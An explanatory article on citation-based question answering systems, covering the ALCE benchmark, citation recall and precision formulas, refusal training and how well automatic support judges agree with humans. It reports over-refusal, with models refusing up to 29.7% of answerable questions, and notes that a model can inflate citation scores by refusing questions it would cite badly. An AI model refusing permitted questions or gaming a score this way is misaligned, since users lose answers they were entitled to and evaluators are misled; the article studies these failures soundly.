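# Attribution scores and refusal training in question-answering systems that cite sources

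## How question answering with citations works

Retrieval-augmented generation answers questions by combining a search engine with a large language model. The search step fetches documents related to the question, and the model writes an answer with those documents in its prompt. Many such systems also attach inline citations, which link each sentence of the answer to one or more of the retrieved documents so that a reader can check it against its source. Bing Chat and Perplexity had brought the format to the public by 2023. When the documents lack the answer, the system is meant to refuse, which means replying that it could not find the information.

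Researchers score these systems on how well the cited documents support the answers and on whether the model refuses the right questions. A model can raise its citation score without improving its answers by refusing the questions on which it would have cited badly. Whether refusal training does more than this is harder to establish than the headline scores make it seem.

### From question to cited answer

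*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, a benchmark whose set-up later studies have reused. One of its questions is "When did the US break away from England?" The corpus is a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, cut into 21 million passages of about 100 words. A retriever, here a neural network that turns texts into vectors and compares them, ranks the passages by closeness to the question and returns the top 100. Only the top five go into the prompt, because the models of the time had room for little more. Each passage has a number and a title, such as "American Revolution". Before the passages, the prompt gives an instruction to write an accurate, concise answer with citations, and two worked examples.

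The model then writes that the United States declared independence on July 2, 1776, and adds markers for documents 1 and 2. Next, it writes that the Treaty of Paris was signed on September 3, 1783, and adds a marker for document 3.

On the test set that contains this question, the top five retrieved passages cover only 56.8% of the answers. The search step doesn't warn of these gaps. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) point out in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* that a semantic search returns its top results even when the answer lies outside its index. If all five passages had been about decolonisation in Africa, Song, Sim and colleagues (2024) would want a stock refusal such as "I couldn't find an answer to your question in the search results", with no claims or citations. They also supply five documents per question in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded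 Attributions*.

Asking for refusals in the prompt does not reliably produce them, at least in smaller models. Chen and colleagues told 12 models to reply "unanswerable" when the passages lacked the answer, and gave them 300 questions with sufficient passages and 300 with insufficient ones. The models answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the insufficient cases. They also refused up to 29.7% of the sufficient ones, which is called over-refusal. Phi-4, the model that answered the fewest insufficient cases, refused 18.3% of the sufficient ones. The largest of the 12 models has 32 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest systems of 2026, but it is relevant to the models Song and colleagues train, which are in the same size range.

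Four test sets recur in this research. The independence question comes from ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, each with several short answers that a full reply must cover. QAMPARI contains questions whose answers are lists, such as the films with Gong Li in the cast, with items spread across Wikipedia. ELI5 contains how, why and what questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", such as how student loans affect getting a mortgage, and requires long answers backed by web pages. Song and colleagues use ExpertQA, a set of questions curated by experts, to test on material unlike their training data.

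The share of answerable questions varies widely between the test sets. With five documents per question, Song and colleagues count 610 answerable and 338 unanswerable questions in their ASQA test set, 295 and 705 in QAMPARI, and 207 and 793 in ELI5. A model that answered every ELI5 question would be wrong to answer about four in five of them.

### Three ways to attach a citation

In the walk-through above, the model writes the citation markers as it writes the sentences. Sources can also be added after the answer is written. Gao and colleagues tested a version in which the model answers "closed-book", with no documents, and the retriever then attaches to each sentence the most similar of the top 100 passages. A similar passage may not support the sentence. For example, a passage about Fourth of July parades may be similar to a sentence about 1776 but lack the date. Song and colleagues therefore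 also tried using an entailment model, a classifier that judges whether one text follows from another, to pick the best match for each closed-book sentence from the five retrieved documents.

Citing while writing did far better in both studies. Gao and colleagues tested ChatGPT on 1,000 ASQA questions and measured citation recall, the share of sentences that their cited documents fully support. Recall was 73.6% for citing while writing and 26.7% for similarity matching. The answers were about equally correct, with 40.4% and 38.3% of the expected short answers. When they read the outputs, they found that closed-book sentences were often right but resembled none of the retrieved passages, so the matching step had no suitable passage to cite.

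Using an entailment model did not fix this. Song and colleagues report citation F1, which combines citation recall with a penalty for superfluous citations. On their 948 ASQA questions, Qwen-2.5-7b scored 75.46 when it cited while writing, 17.92 with entailment matching and 4.19 with similarity matching. It answered between 91% and 92% of the questions in each case, so the three scores are comparable. With LLaMA-3-8b, entailment matching scored lower than similarity matching, 5.95 against 28.01, with 77.53% of the questions answered. This is odd, because an entailment model also does the scoring, so one would expect entailment matching to score higher. LLaMA-3-8b scored 86.50 when it cited while writing, but it answered only 1.48% of the questions, so that score rests on about 14 answers.

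In both comparisons, the answers that received their citations afterwards came from a model that had read no documents, so the gap confounds the timing of the citations with the source of the text. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia et al., 2025) found the opposite ordering on ALCE. Its strongest method for citing afterwards, which retrieves evidence repeatedly and verifies each citation, reached 75% coverage and 42% correctness, against 37% and 21% for its strongest method of citing while writing. These scores measure whether citations match a reference list, not whether a document supports a sentence.

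The definitions are also hard to reconcile with the results. Saxena and colleagues describe coverage in nearly the same words as recall, and define correctness as the harmonic mean of precision and recall. If coverage were the same as recall, the 27% coverage they report on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, would limit correctness to 43%, but they report 94%. Coverage must therefore measure something the definition leaves out. The study is decent evidence that citing afterwards need not be poor, but only weak evidence of how large any advantage is.

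*C$^2$-Cite* (2026) describes another kind of late citation, which uses the model's hidden states or attention patterns to trace a finished sentence back to its sources. Similarity and entailment matching do not use this information. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call citations from a separate retrieval step unfaithful by design, because they cannot reflect how the model arrived at its answer.

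### Truth, support, influence and answerability

That objection concerns only one of four properties that discussions of "grounded" answers tend to run together.

An answer is **true** if it matches the facts about the world, whatever the documents contain. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) asked their system GopherCite what drinking Red Bull gives you. It answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Human raters accepted this false answer as plausible and supported. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, raters found 59.3% of the system's answers plausible and supported but only 22.2% truthful and informative.

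**Support** is a relation between a sentence and a document. Most later work starts from the definition that Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) gave in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. A sentence *s* is attributable to a source *P* if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to *P*, *s*". Their example is the sentence that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. The source passage supports it without stating his age, because a reader can work it out from his birth date in February 1943 and the album's release date in November 1968. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave aside whether the source is right.

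**Influence** means that the document helped to cause the answer. Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Germany and gives it a document containing the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin". The model answers "Berlin" and cites the document. Wallat and colleagues point out that this output looks the same whether the model took the answer from the document or already had it and then found a document that agreed. Comparing the answer with its source can't distinguish the two cases.

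**Answerability** depends on the question and the documents, not on the system's answer. Chen and colleagues use the example of asking when the director of *Parasite* was born. If one passage names the director, Bong Joon-ho, and another gives his birth year, 1969, the question is answerable. If the passage about his birth is replaced with one about an award the film won in 2019, the question becomes unanswerable, although the fact is easy to find elsewhere. Such cases are common enough that *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020), an analysis of 800 unanswerable questions in six languages, puts them in their own category. These are factual questions that are unanswerable only because retrieval missed an article with the answer.

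### Documents only, or documents and memory

A model asked for a person's birth year may answer "1969" even when the year is missing from its documents. *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of memory in these systems: the text collection they search and the parametric knowledge stored in the model's weights during training. An answer from the weights can be correct but ungrounded, because a reader could not infer it from the retrieved documents.

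In experiments by Gao and colleagues, ChatGPT covered 18.6% of the expected claims on ELI5 without any documents and 12.0% with five passages. On this evidence, retrieval made the answers easier to check but somewhat less complete. Gao and colleagues attribute part of the loss to irrelevant passages that distracted the model.

Song and colleagues hold that every claim in an answer should be derivable from the documents. If the documents don't contain the answer to a question, they count any answer as a hallucination, even a correct one, though they concede that the model's own knowledge is welcome in many applications. Chen and colleagues also defend the documents-only view, but for a different reason. They argue that training that rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones teaches a model the limits of its own knowledge, but gives it no practice in judging the evidence it is given.

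Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Divide-Then-Align*, take the other side. They define the knowledge boundary of the whole system as a union,

$$KB_{\text{rag}} = KB_{\text{param}} \cup KB_{r},$$

where $KB_{\text{param}}$ is the set of questions the model answers correctly without documents and $KB_r$ the set whose answers the retrieved passages contain. Only questions outside both sets call for a refusal. A documents-only rule, they object, throws away answers the model could have given. Their counts for LLaMA-2-13B show how much the cost varies. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the model knew the answer and the passages lacked it in 1,978 of 11,108 cases, or 18%. On Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries, the figure was 105 of 3,605, or 3%.

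Even Sun and colleagues train the model to prefer a refusal over the correct answer when a question falls outside both sets. They argue that rewarding correct but unsupported answers would encourage guessing.

The disagreement is over what the answer is for. The documents-only rule produces fewer correct answers, and far fewer on trivia, which is a drawback for someone who wants the right answer as often as possible. But a recalled fact has no retrieved document to cite, so it adds little for someone who plans to check the answer by following its citations. None of the nine metrics that Sun and colleagues use concerns citations. Research on cited answers mostly follows the documents-only rule, under which a question is unanswerable if the retrieved documents don't contain the answer, even if the answer is well known.

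### From unanswerable questions to quoted evidence

The study of refusals began with reading comprehension, where a system gets a single paragraph and a question about it. In the first version of SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, every question had an answer in its paragraph, so a system could succeed by picking the phrase that looked most likely. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) added 53,775 questions whose answers were not in the paragraph. Crowdworkers wrote them to look answerable, with a tempting wrong answer in the text. For example, one question asks for the name of a 1937 treaty on whaling. The paragraph mentions the treaty without naming it, but a few words later it mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act, which a system could mistake for the answer.

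The best system scored 66.3 F1 on the new test set, and humans scored 89.5. Scores that give credit for refusals have had a weakness from the start, which is that a system can earn points by refusing every question. A baseline that did this scored 48.9 on the same test set, because about half the questions were unanswerable and refusing those earned full marks.

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), published in the same month as Rashkin and colleagues' standard, described a version of GPT-3 that searched the web, copied extracts from pages and composed an answer with references to them. The references were required so that people could judge the factual accuracy of each answer without doing independent research. On ELI5 questions, human judges preferred the best model's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. They preferred them to the top-voted Reddit answers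 69% of the time, with the citations removed for that comparison.

A few months later, Menick and colleagues at DeepMind built GopherCite, which had to support each answer with a verbatim quote and could decline to answer. Raters judged its answers both plausible and supported for 80% of questions in a filtered set of Natural Questions and 67% in a filtered set of ELI5. When the system declined about 30% of the questions, these figures rose to about 90% and 80% for the questions it answered.

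The team trained the model always to answer, and used a separate reward model, which predicts human ratings, to replace any answer scoring below a threshold with "I don't know". This raised the share of good answers from 80% to 90% without changing any of the answers that remained. The Natural Questions comparison had 115 questions, so roughly 92 answers were good before the threshold was applied and 72 after. The threshold removed about 35 answers, some 20 of which were good.

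## Computing citation recall and precision

Human raters decided whether GopherCite's quotes supported its answers. Human rating is expensive and hard for other researchers to reproduce, so Gao and colleagues used an entailment model instead in ALCE. The model outputs yes or no for one sentence at a time, and the citation scores are calculated by counting these outputs. Song and colleagues adopted the same scores for the citation part of their Trust-Score, but their published precision rule differs from ALCE's and penalizes useless citations less.

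### The verdict on one sentence

ALCE uses TRUE, an entailment model with 11 billion parameters. TRUE is a version of T5, a general language model, that was fine-tuned on six datasets of text pairs, including FEVER, SNLI and MNLI. In SNLI and MNLI, people labelled whether one sentence follows from another.

The model's input is a single string. The word "premise" comes before the cited passage, which starts with its title, and the word "hypothesis" comes before the sentence, with its citation markers removed. If the sentence cites several passages, the premise contains all of them. The model outputs "1" if the premise entails the hypothesis. *run_eli5_eval.py*, an adapted copy of ALCE's scoring script, converts any other output to 0, so a sentence with one unsupported detail gets the same score as one that is entirely made up.

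For ASQA and ELI5, the model's input contains neither the question nor the rest of the answer. If a sentence is "He was born in 1969", the model receives it without the name that "He" refers to. For QAMPARI, the script treats each list item as a separate statement and puts the question in front of it. For the question about Gong Li's films, one hypothesis would be the question followed by "Mulan".

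ALCE also runs TRUE in the opposite direction to measure correctness on ELI5. The system's answer is then the premise, and the hypothesis is a claim that another language model extracted from the reference answer. Citation scores don't use a reference answer.

### Recall, precision and F1

Let $C_i$ be the set of documents that sentence $s_i$ cites, and let $\phi(C_i, s_i)$ be 1 if the model finds that these documents together entail the sentence, and 0 otherwise. The citation recall of the sentence is

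$$
R(s_i) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } C_i \neq \emptyset \text{ and } \phi(C_i, s_i) = 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}
$$

A sentence without a citation scores 0, regardless of its content. Gao and colleagues justify this scoring by observing that almost all sentences in the models' answers contain information that needs a source.

Precision applies to each citation separately. ALCE calls a citation $c_{ij}$ "irrelevant" if it does not support the sentence alone and the remaining citations support the sentence without it. A citation earns a point if it is not irrelevant and its sentence has a recall of 1. Written as one condition, $P(c_{ij}) = 1$ if and only if

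$$
\phi(C_i, s_i) = 1 \;\text{ and }\; \big[\, \phi(c_{ij}, s_i) = 1 \;\text{ or }\; \phi(C_i \setminus \{c_{ij}\}, s_i) = 0 \,\big].
$$

Citation precision allows redundant sources. If each of two documents supports the sentence on its own, both earn the point. Gao and colleagues allowed this because human writers often cite redundant sources to add credibility, and readers may welcome several for a critical claim such as medical advice.

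An answer's recall is the mean over its sentences, and its precision is the mean over its citations. The dataset scores $\bar{R}$ and $\bar{P}$ are the means over answers. Gao and colleagues list the two separately in their results, while Song and colleagues and the adapted script combine them into citation F1:

$$
F_1 = \frac{2\,\bar{R}\,\bar{P}}{\bar{R} + \bar{P}}.
$$

The F1 score for a set of answers depends on whether F1 is computed before or after averaging. Suppose one answer has recall 1 and precision 0.5, and another has recall 0.5 and precision 1. Each answer has an F1 of 0.67, so the average F1 is also 0.67, but averaging recall and precision first gives an F1 of 0.75.

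A poor answer can score high on both measures. Gao and colleagues used the first two sentences of the top-ranked passage as the answer, with a citation to that passage. On ASQA, this method scored 98.7 for both recall and precision, far above ChatGPT. But its answers contained only 18.9% of the expected short answers, less than half of ChatGPT's share. ALCE therefore reports correctness alongside the citation scores.

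### A worked example

The following invented answer to the independence question has three sentences and four citations.

| Sentence | Cites | Content of the cited documents |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The United States declared independence on July 2, 1776. | 1 and 2 | Document 1 states the full date. Document 2 gives only the year. |
| 2. Britain recognised American independence in the Treaty of Paris, signed in 1783. | 3 and 4 | Document 3 describes the recognition without a date. Document 4 gives the date of the treaty but not its terms. |
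| 3. Many loyalists left for Canada. | nothing | |

The cited documents fully support sentences 1 and 2, and sentence 3 has no citation, so recall is 2/3.

For precision, document 1 earns a point because it supports sentence 1 alone. Document 2 earns nothing, because it does not support the sentence alone and document 1 is enough without it. Documents 3 and 4 each fail alone, but removing either one leaves sentence 2 without full support, so both earn a point. Precision is 3/4, and

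$$
F_1 = \frac{2 \times \tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{3}{4}}{\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{3}{4}} = \frac{12}{17} \approx 0.71.
$$

Precision is higher than recall here because the uncited sentence lowers only recall. The gap can be much wider. In *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models*, Qian, Fan and colleagues (2024) measured a recall of 15.8 and a precision of 39.1 for Llama-2-7b on ELI5, so the model probably left many sentences uncited.

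The calculation assumes that adding document 2 to the premise does not change the verdict on sentence 1. Extra information cannot logically undo existing support, but TRUE is a neural network and may not follow this rule. If the longer premise changed the verdict to 0, sentence 1 would get a recall of 0 and document 1 would lose its precision point, even though document 1 supports the sentence on its own.

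### Credit for useless citations

Song and colleagues print a shorter precision rule, which is equation 12 in their paper:

$$
P(c_{ij}) = \phi(c_{ij}, s_i) \;\text{ OR }\; \neg\,\phi(C_i \setminus \{c_{ij}\}, s_i).
$$

In the paper's explanation, a citation's precision is 0 if and only if the cited document does not support the sentence but the other citations together do. This explanation omits ALCE's first condition, that the whole set of citations must support the sentence.

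If a sentence's only citation is to an unrelated document, removing that citation leaves nothing to support the sentence. This satisfies the second half of the rule, so the citation gets a full point, whereas it would get none under ALCE's rule.

In the worked example, the two rules agree because every cited sentence has full support. They differ if sentence 3 cites an unrelated document 5. Recall stays at 2/3, but ALCE's precision falls to 3/5 and its F1 falls from 0.71 to 0.63. Under equation 12, the unrelated citation raises precision to 4/5 and F1 to 0.73.

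The effect is largest when every sentence in an answer has exactly one citation. ALCE's precision and F1 then both equal recall. Under equation 12, precision is always 1 and F1 becomes $2R/(1+R)$, so a recall of 0.5 would give an F1 of 0.67 instead of 0.50. Equation 12 would also narrow the gap between good and mediocre systems. The F1 scores of two systems with recalls of 0.5 and 0.8 would differ by 0.22 instead of 0.30.

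ALCE's published results fit its stricter rule. When Gao and colleagues matched one passage to each closed-book sentence, recall and precision were identical on all three test sets. On ELI5, both were 15.5. Equation 12 would have given a precision of 100. The code in *run_eli5_eval.py* matches ALCE's text. It tests citations one by one only if the full set has passed, and it scores a lone citation the same as its sentence.

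It is less clear which rule produced the published Trust-Scores. Song and colleagues write that they adopt the measure from ALCE, so the missing condition may be only a notation error. But the description of *Trust Eval*, the software they released to compute the scores, also lists only the two tests in equation 12. If the code follows the printed rule, the citation scores are too high for systems that attach one weak source to each sentence.

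The Citelab toolkit has a similar omission. Its *evaluator.py* contains two precision calculations, one of which follows ALCE. The other handles a single citation correctly but drops the full-support condition when a sentence has two or more, so two documents that support none of the sentence, even together, each get a point.

### Averaging over answers and refusals

The choice of questions to average over can change a citation score more than any of these rules. A refusal has no citations, so its recall is 0 under ALCE's rules, and the adapted script also gives it a precision of 0. Song and colleagues average only over the questions the model answered, so a refusal has no direct effect on their citation F1.

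The two versions are easy to convert. If a model answers a share $a$ of the questions and every refusal scores 0, both recall and precision over all questions are $a$ times their values over answered questions. The same is then true of F1:

$$
F_1^{\text{all}} = a \times F_1^{\text{answered}}.
$$

On ASQA, LLaMA-3-8b's score would fall from 86.50 to about 1.3 because the model refused nearly every question. Qwen-2.5-7b's score would fall only from 75.46 to about 70, so it would rank above LLaMA-3-8b.

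In a sample result from the *Trust Eval* documentation, the model answered five of what appear to be ten questions. Its citation F1 is 54.5 over the answered questions and 31.3 over all questions. Only the first number is used in the Trust-Score. The formula gives 27.3 for the second, so at least one response that the software classed as a refusal must have contained a supported citation.

Averaging citation F1 over all questions would stop a model from gaining by refusing the hard ones, but it would also penalise the model for correctly refusing when the documents lack the answer. Averaging over only the answered questions avoids this penalty, but the score is hard to interpret without the answered ratio.

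Averages can also differ in how much weight they give long answers. ALCE gives each answer equal weight. Qian and colleagues describe recall as an average over all sentences in the dataset, which gives long answers more weight. Suppose one answer consists of a single supported sentence, and another has four sentences, of which one is supported. Recall is 0.63 when averaged by answer and 0.40 when averaged by sentence.

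The scripts also limit how much of a long answer counts toward the score. ALCE scores only the first paragraph, cutting the answer at the first line break because some of the older models wrote irrelevant material after it. *run_eli5_eval.py* uses at most three citations per sentence by default. *evaluator.py* has the same limit and also stops after three sentences, so a fourth sentence without a source would not lower the score.

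### Uncited sentences and redundant sources

Qian and colleagues argue that ALCE too harshly penalizes sentences that need no citation, such as "Next, I will answer the question from the following aspects". Their revised recall excludes any uncited sentence that the retrieved documents together do not support. On ASQA, this raised recall by 0.4 to 3.1 points, depending on the model.

This rule cannot distinguish a transitional phrase from a fabrication. In the worked example, if none of the retrieved documents mentions loyalists, the rule excludes sentence 3, which raises recall from 2/3 to 1 and F1 to 0.86. If the documents do mention them, the sentence counts and recall remains 2/3. The rule therefore penalizes an uncited claim that the documents support, but not one from the model's memory. ALCE's harsher rule is better for measuring whether answers stay within their sources.

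Their criticism of ALCE's precision is stronger. Suppose a sentence states two facts and cites three documents. Documents A and B both contain the first fact, and document C contains the second. Removing A leaves B and C, which still support the sentence, so ALCE counts A as irrelevant, and it counts B as irrelevant for the same reason. Only C counts as relevant, so precision is 1/3, even though A and B each support half of the sentence. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this flaw in an appendix.

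Under the revised rule, a citation earns a point if it supports the sentence alone, or if adding it to a group of the other citations makes that group support the sentence when it didn't before. C doesn't support the sentence alone but does when combined with either A or B, so all three documents earn a point. If a sentence has only one citation and that citation doesn't support it, the citation still earns no point.

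Qian and colleagues scored the same answers with both sets of rules. They used versions of the ALCE data in which the five documents in the prompt were chosen to cover as much of the answer as possible. On ASQA, GPT-3.5-turbo's precision rose from 51.9 to 67.6. Its F1 rose from 52.2 to 60.0, which moved it from fifth to third among the seven models given examples in the prompt but no extra training.

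Part of this difference may come from something other than the definitions. Any citation that earns a point under ALCE's rule should also earn one under the revised rule, so with the same verdicts and the same averaging, precision could not fall. Yet on WebGLM-QA, a set of questions with cited answers written by GPT-3, the revised precision was 4 to 8 points lower for all six fine-tuned models, so the two calculations must differ in some other way. One possible cause is the printed formula, which can be read as excluding the complete set of other citations. Two documents that support a sentence only together would then both lose their points.

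### Partial support, claims and position

ALCE's human annotators could choose between full, partial and no support, while TRUE has only two verdicts. Their choices were used to calculate a more lenient precision score, in which a citation earned a point if its sentence had full support and the cited document supported at least part of it. In the worked example, document 2 would earn a point for giving the year, making precision 4/4 and F1 0.80. Gao and colleagues also describe a stricter rule, taken from an audit of search engines, that gives credit for partial support only if no cited document supports the whole sentence alone. Document 2 would fail again under this rule because document 1 supports the whole sentence.

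Gao and colleagues did not automate either rule. They tried prompting ChatGPT to recognise partial support, with poor results. Some newer evaluations use a language model to assign a graded score. *WINSYN* (Sutradhar, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) tests question answering over simulated company emails and uses GPT-5.4 to rate, from 0 to 1, how well the claims in each answer are grounded in the retrieved evidence. The two systems tested averaged between 0.88 and 0.93 on the four datasets. This rating covers the whole answer and everything the system retrieved, so a true claim with the wrong citation could still score well.

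Graders can also give a sentence partial credit, such as half a point when the source supports only part of it. This distinguishes a sentence with one unsupported detail from a complete invention, but that detail may be the part the reader needs. A sentence that gives the right treaty and the wrong year would earn the same half point as one that gets only the year right.

Claim-level scoring instead splits the sentence into smaller statements and judges each one separately. Sentence 2 in the example contains two claims, that Britain recognised American independence in the Treaty of Paris and that the treaty was signed in 1783. ALCE does something similar for QAMPARI, where each list item counts separately. If an answer names five films and the citations support four of them, recall is 0.8, whereas it would be 0 if the scorer treated the list as one sentence. Claim-level scoring adds a step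 that can go wrong, since the scorer must divide the text correctly before judging the pieces.

*ALiiCE* (2024) uses the grammatical structure of a sentence to divide it into claims, then computes recall and precision for the citations at each position. Suppose a sentence gives the date of the declaration and then the date of the treaty, with a citation after each. If the model swaps the two citations, ALCE's scores do not change, because ALCE pools all the citations in a sentence. A positional score can detect the swap, which would send readers to the wrong documents. *ALiiCE* also measures how much the positions of citations vary. The language models it evaluated were weak at placing citations precisely within a sentence.

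The evaluation toolkit DeepEval gives the entire answer a single score. A language model returns 1 if the passages support every factual claim and every citation points to a passage that supports its claim, and 0 otherwise.

The table below applies these units to the worked example, first as it stands and then without the citation to document 4. Without that citation, sentence 2 has support for the recognition but not for the date. The second row assumes that the retrieved documents do not mention loyalists.

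| How support is counted | Original answer | Without document 4 |
|---|---|---|
| By sentence, as in ALCE | 2/3 = 0.67 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| By sentence, leaving out uncited sentences that the documents do not support | 2/2 = 1.00 | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| By sentence, with half a point for partial support | 2/3 = 0.67 | 1.5/3 = 0.50 |
| By claim, with two claims in sentence 2 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| One verdict for the whole answer | 0 | 0 |

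The original answer scores from 0 to 1 depending on the unit. Removing one citation halves ALCE's recall, lowers the claim-level score by a third and the half-credit score by a quarter, and leaves the whole-answer verdict unchanged.

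## How often automatic support judges are right

Every citation score in the previous section depends on a support judge's verdicts. If the judge wrongly rejects a sentence, the score falls as it would for a bad citation. In 2023, Gao and colleagues compared TRUE, the judge used in ALCE, with human annotators and found that TRUE was right about most sentences. In later tests on other datasets, its accuracy ranged from little better than chance to 85%.

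### ALCE's check against human annotators

The annotators judged answers by ChatGPT and Vicuna-13B to a sample of ASQA and ELI5 questions. Measured against their labels, TRUE was 85.1% accurate for citation recall and 77.6% accurate for citation precision. A judge that approved every sentence would have been about 55% accurate on recall, because the annotators found roughly that share of sentences fully supported. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (1 is perfect agreement), was 0.698 for recall and 0.525 for precision.

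TRUE's main weakness was judging partial support. The annotators could give credit for partial support, and they accepted about a third of the citations that TRUE flagged as irrelevant.

TRUE matched the annotators more closely on average scores than on individual verdicts. On ASQA, ChatGPT's recall was 74.7 according to the annotators and 75.3 according to TRUE, and Vicuna-13B's was 51.6 and 50.3. TRUE's two kinds of error nearly cancelled out. It missed 17.7% of the sentences with insufficient support, but it also wrongly flagged enough adequately supported sentences to bring its total to about 98 for every 100 that the annotators flagged.

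TRUE's errors did not cancel out when it was used to pick the answer with the highest citation recall from four that ChatGPT wrote for each question. On ASQA, this raised recall by 8.6 points according to TRUE but by only 4.6 according to the annotators. On ELI5, the gain was 10.2 points according to TRUE and 8.9 according to the annotators. Choosing answers by a judge's scores favours those it scores too high, and training a model with the judge that later scores it carries the same risk.

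### Eight scorers on five test sets

*Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, June 2026) tests whether a scorer that works on one dataset also works on others. Its main data are 1,610 examples from *AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024). Each example has a sentence from a generated answer, the evidence it cites and a human label for whether the evidence supports the sentence. Half the examples are labelled as supported.

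The examples come from four sources. AttributedQA has short answers to real search queries, and LFQA has long answers to ELI5 questions. Stanford-GenSearch has answers from commercial search engines such as Bing Chat, and ExpertQA has answers to specialists' questions. The audit also used 2,150 examples from HAGRID, a separate set of long answers that cite short quotes.

Five of the eight scorers were not trained to judge support. One measures the share of words the sentence and the evidence have in common, two compare vectors for the whole texts, and one combines word overlap with a vector comparison. The fifth, BERTScore, matches each word to the most similar word in the other text. The other three are an entailment model trained on MNLI, another trained on FEVER, and MiniCheck, a small model built to check claims against documents.

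These scorers output a number instead of a yes or no, so the audit compares them by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If $S^+$ is the score of a randomly chosen supported example and $S^-$ that of an unsupported one, then

$$
\text{AUROC} = \Pr(S^+ > S^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(S^+ = S^-).
$$

A scorer that always ranks the supported example higher gets 1, and one that guesses gets 0.5. The table gives the results for five of the eight.

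| Test set | Examples | Word overlap | BERTScore | MNLI model | FEVER model | MiniCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA | 230 | 0.634 | 0.692 | 0.904 | 0.897 | 0.884 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 600 | 0.818 | 0.838 | 0.822 | 0.765 | 0.783 |
| ExpertQA | 612 | 0.539 | 0.569 | 0.565 | 0.608 | 0.577 |
| LFQA | 168 | 0.802 | 0.909 | 0.531 | 0.720 | 0.852 |
| HAGRID | 2,150 | 0.752 | 0.793 | 0.800 | 0.787 | 0.791 |

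The MNLI model is the best scorer on AttributedQA but is close to chance on LFQA, where counting shared words works far better. LFQA is the smallest set, but the gap of 0.378 there between BERTScore and the MNLI model is too large to be sampling error (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.50). The ranking of all eight scorers largely reverses between the two sets, with a Kendall's τ of −0.64 (1 means identical rankings and −1 means opposite ones).

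The audit did not establish why the MNLI model did so much worse on LFQA and ExpertQA than on AttributedQA. Longer evidence alone does not explain the gap, although evidence averages 321 words in LFQA and 103 in AttributedQA. Ding and colleagues doubled the amount of text the model could read, but its AUROC on LFQA stayed at 0.53. When they compared only examples with evidence of similar length, it still scored 0.934 on AttributedQA and 0.597 on ExpertQA. Long answers alone can't be the cause either, because the same model was the best of the eight on HAGRID.

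### The cost of using one scorer everywhere

Ding and colleagues call a scorer portable if it stays within the 95% confidence interval of the best scorer on every dataset. None of the eight scorers was portable across the four AttributionBench sources. The results were similar with a fixed margin. No scorer came within 0.05 of the best on all four sources, and only MiniCheck came within 0.10.

Regret is the gap in AUROC between the chosen scorer and the best one for a given dataset. Using MiniCheck on all four datasets gives an average regret of 0.044. This is modest, but one has to see the results on all four to know that MiniCheck is the safe choice.

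To imitate a researcher facing a new dataset, they hid one dataset at a time and picked the scorer with the best average on the other three. With LFQA hidden, they picked the MNLI model, which scored 0.531 on LFQA. With AttributedQA hidden, they picked BERTScore, which scored 0.692 on AttributedQA, where 0.904 was possible. The average regret was 0.172, about four times that of MiniCheck.

The audit's second collection supports the case for MiniCheck. On eight datasets from LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of claims checked against documents, MiniCheck was the best scorer on four and had an average regret of 0.015. The MNLI model's scores ranged from 0.494 to 0.946. The benchmark favors MiniCheck because the same research team created both the benchmark and the model. According to *GauntletScore* (2026), that team showed a small model trained on synthetic data could match GPT-4 on the task, and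 several later checkers follow the same approach.

The audit compares scorers on individual sentences. Ding and colleagues did not test whether switching scorers would change the ranking of complete question-answering systems, and all their data are in English.

### TRUE on the same datasets

TRUE was not among the eight scorers, but Li and colleagues had tested it on these datasets without training it further. The table shows their error counts as rates, calculated from the equal split of supported and unsupported examples in each set.

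| Test set | Accuracy | Supported sentences approved | Unsupported sentences approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA | 85.2% | 86.0% | 15.6% |
| LFQA | 80.9% | 64.2% | 2.4% |
| HAGRID | 78.8% | 86.4% | 28.8% |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 68.5% | 69.4% | 32.4% |
| ExpertQA | 54.9% | 45.4% | 35.6% |

The audit's most striking result, the MNLI model's failure on LFQA, does not apply to TRUE, the judge ALCE uses. But TRUE makes different kinds of errors on different datasets. On LFQA it rejects over a third of the supported sentences and approves almost no unsupported ones, while on HAGRID it approves more than a quarter of the unsupported sentences.

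The ExpertQA result matters most because ExpertQA is one of Song and colleagues' test sets. Problems with the human labels may partly explain the poor result, since every scorer in the audit did badly on this set and the best reached only 0.618. The answers and evidence in AttributionBench also differ from those in Song and colleagues' tests. But neither point is a good reason to trust TRUE on ExpertQA.

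### Language models as judges

Prompting a large language model to judge support avoids the worst failures. Ding and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to rate support from 0 to 1 on 120 examples from each AttributionBench source. Its AUROC was 0.918 on AttributedQA, 0.878 on LFQA, 0.794 on Stanford-GenSearch and 0.731 on ExpertQA. The best of the eight scorers did better on LFQA and Stanford-GenSearch, but all eight scored well below it on ExpertQA.

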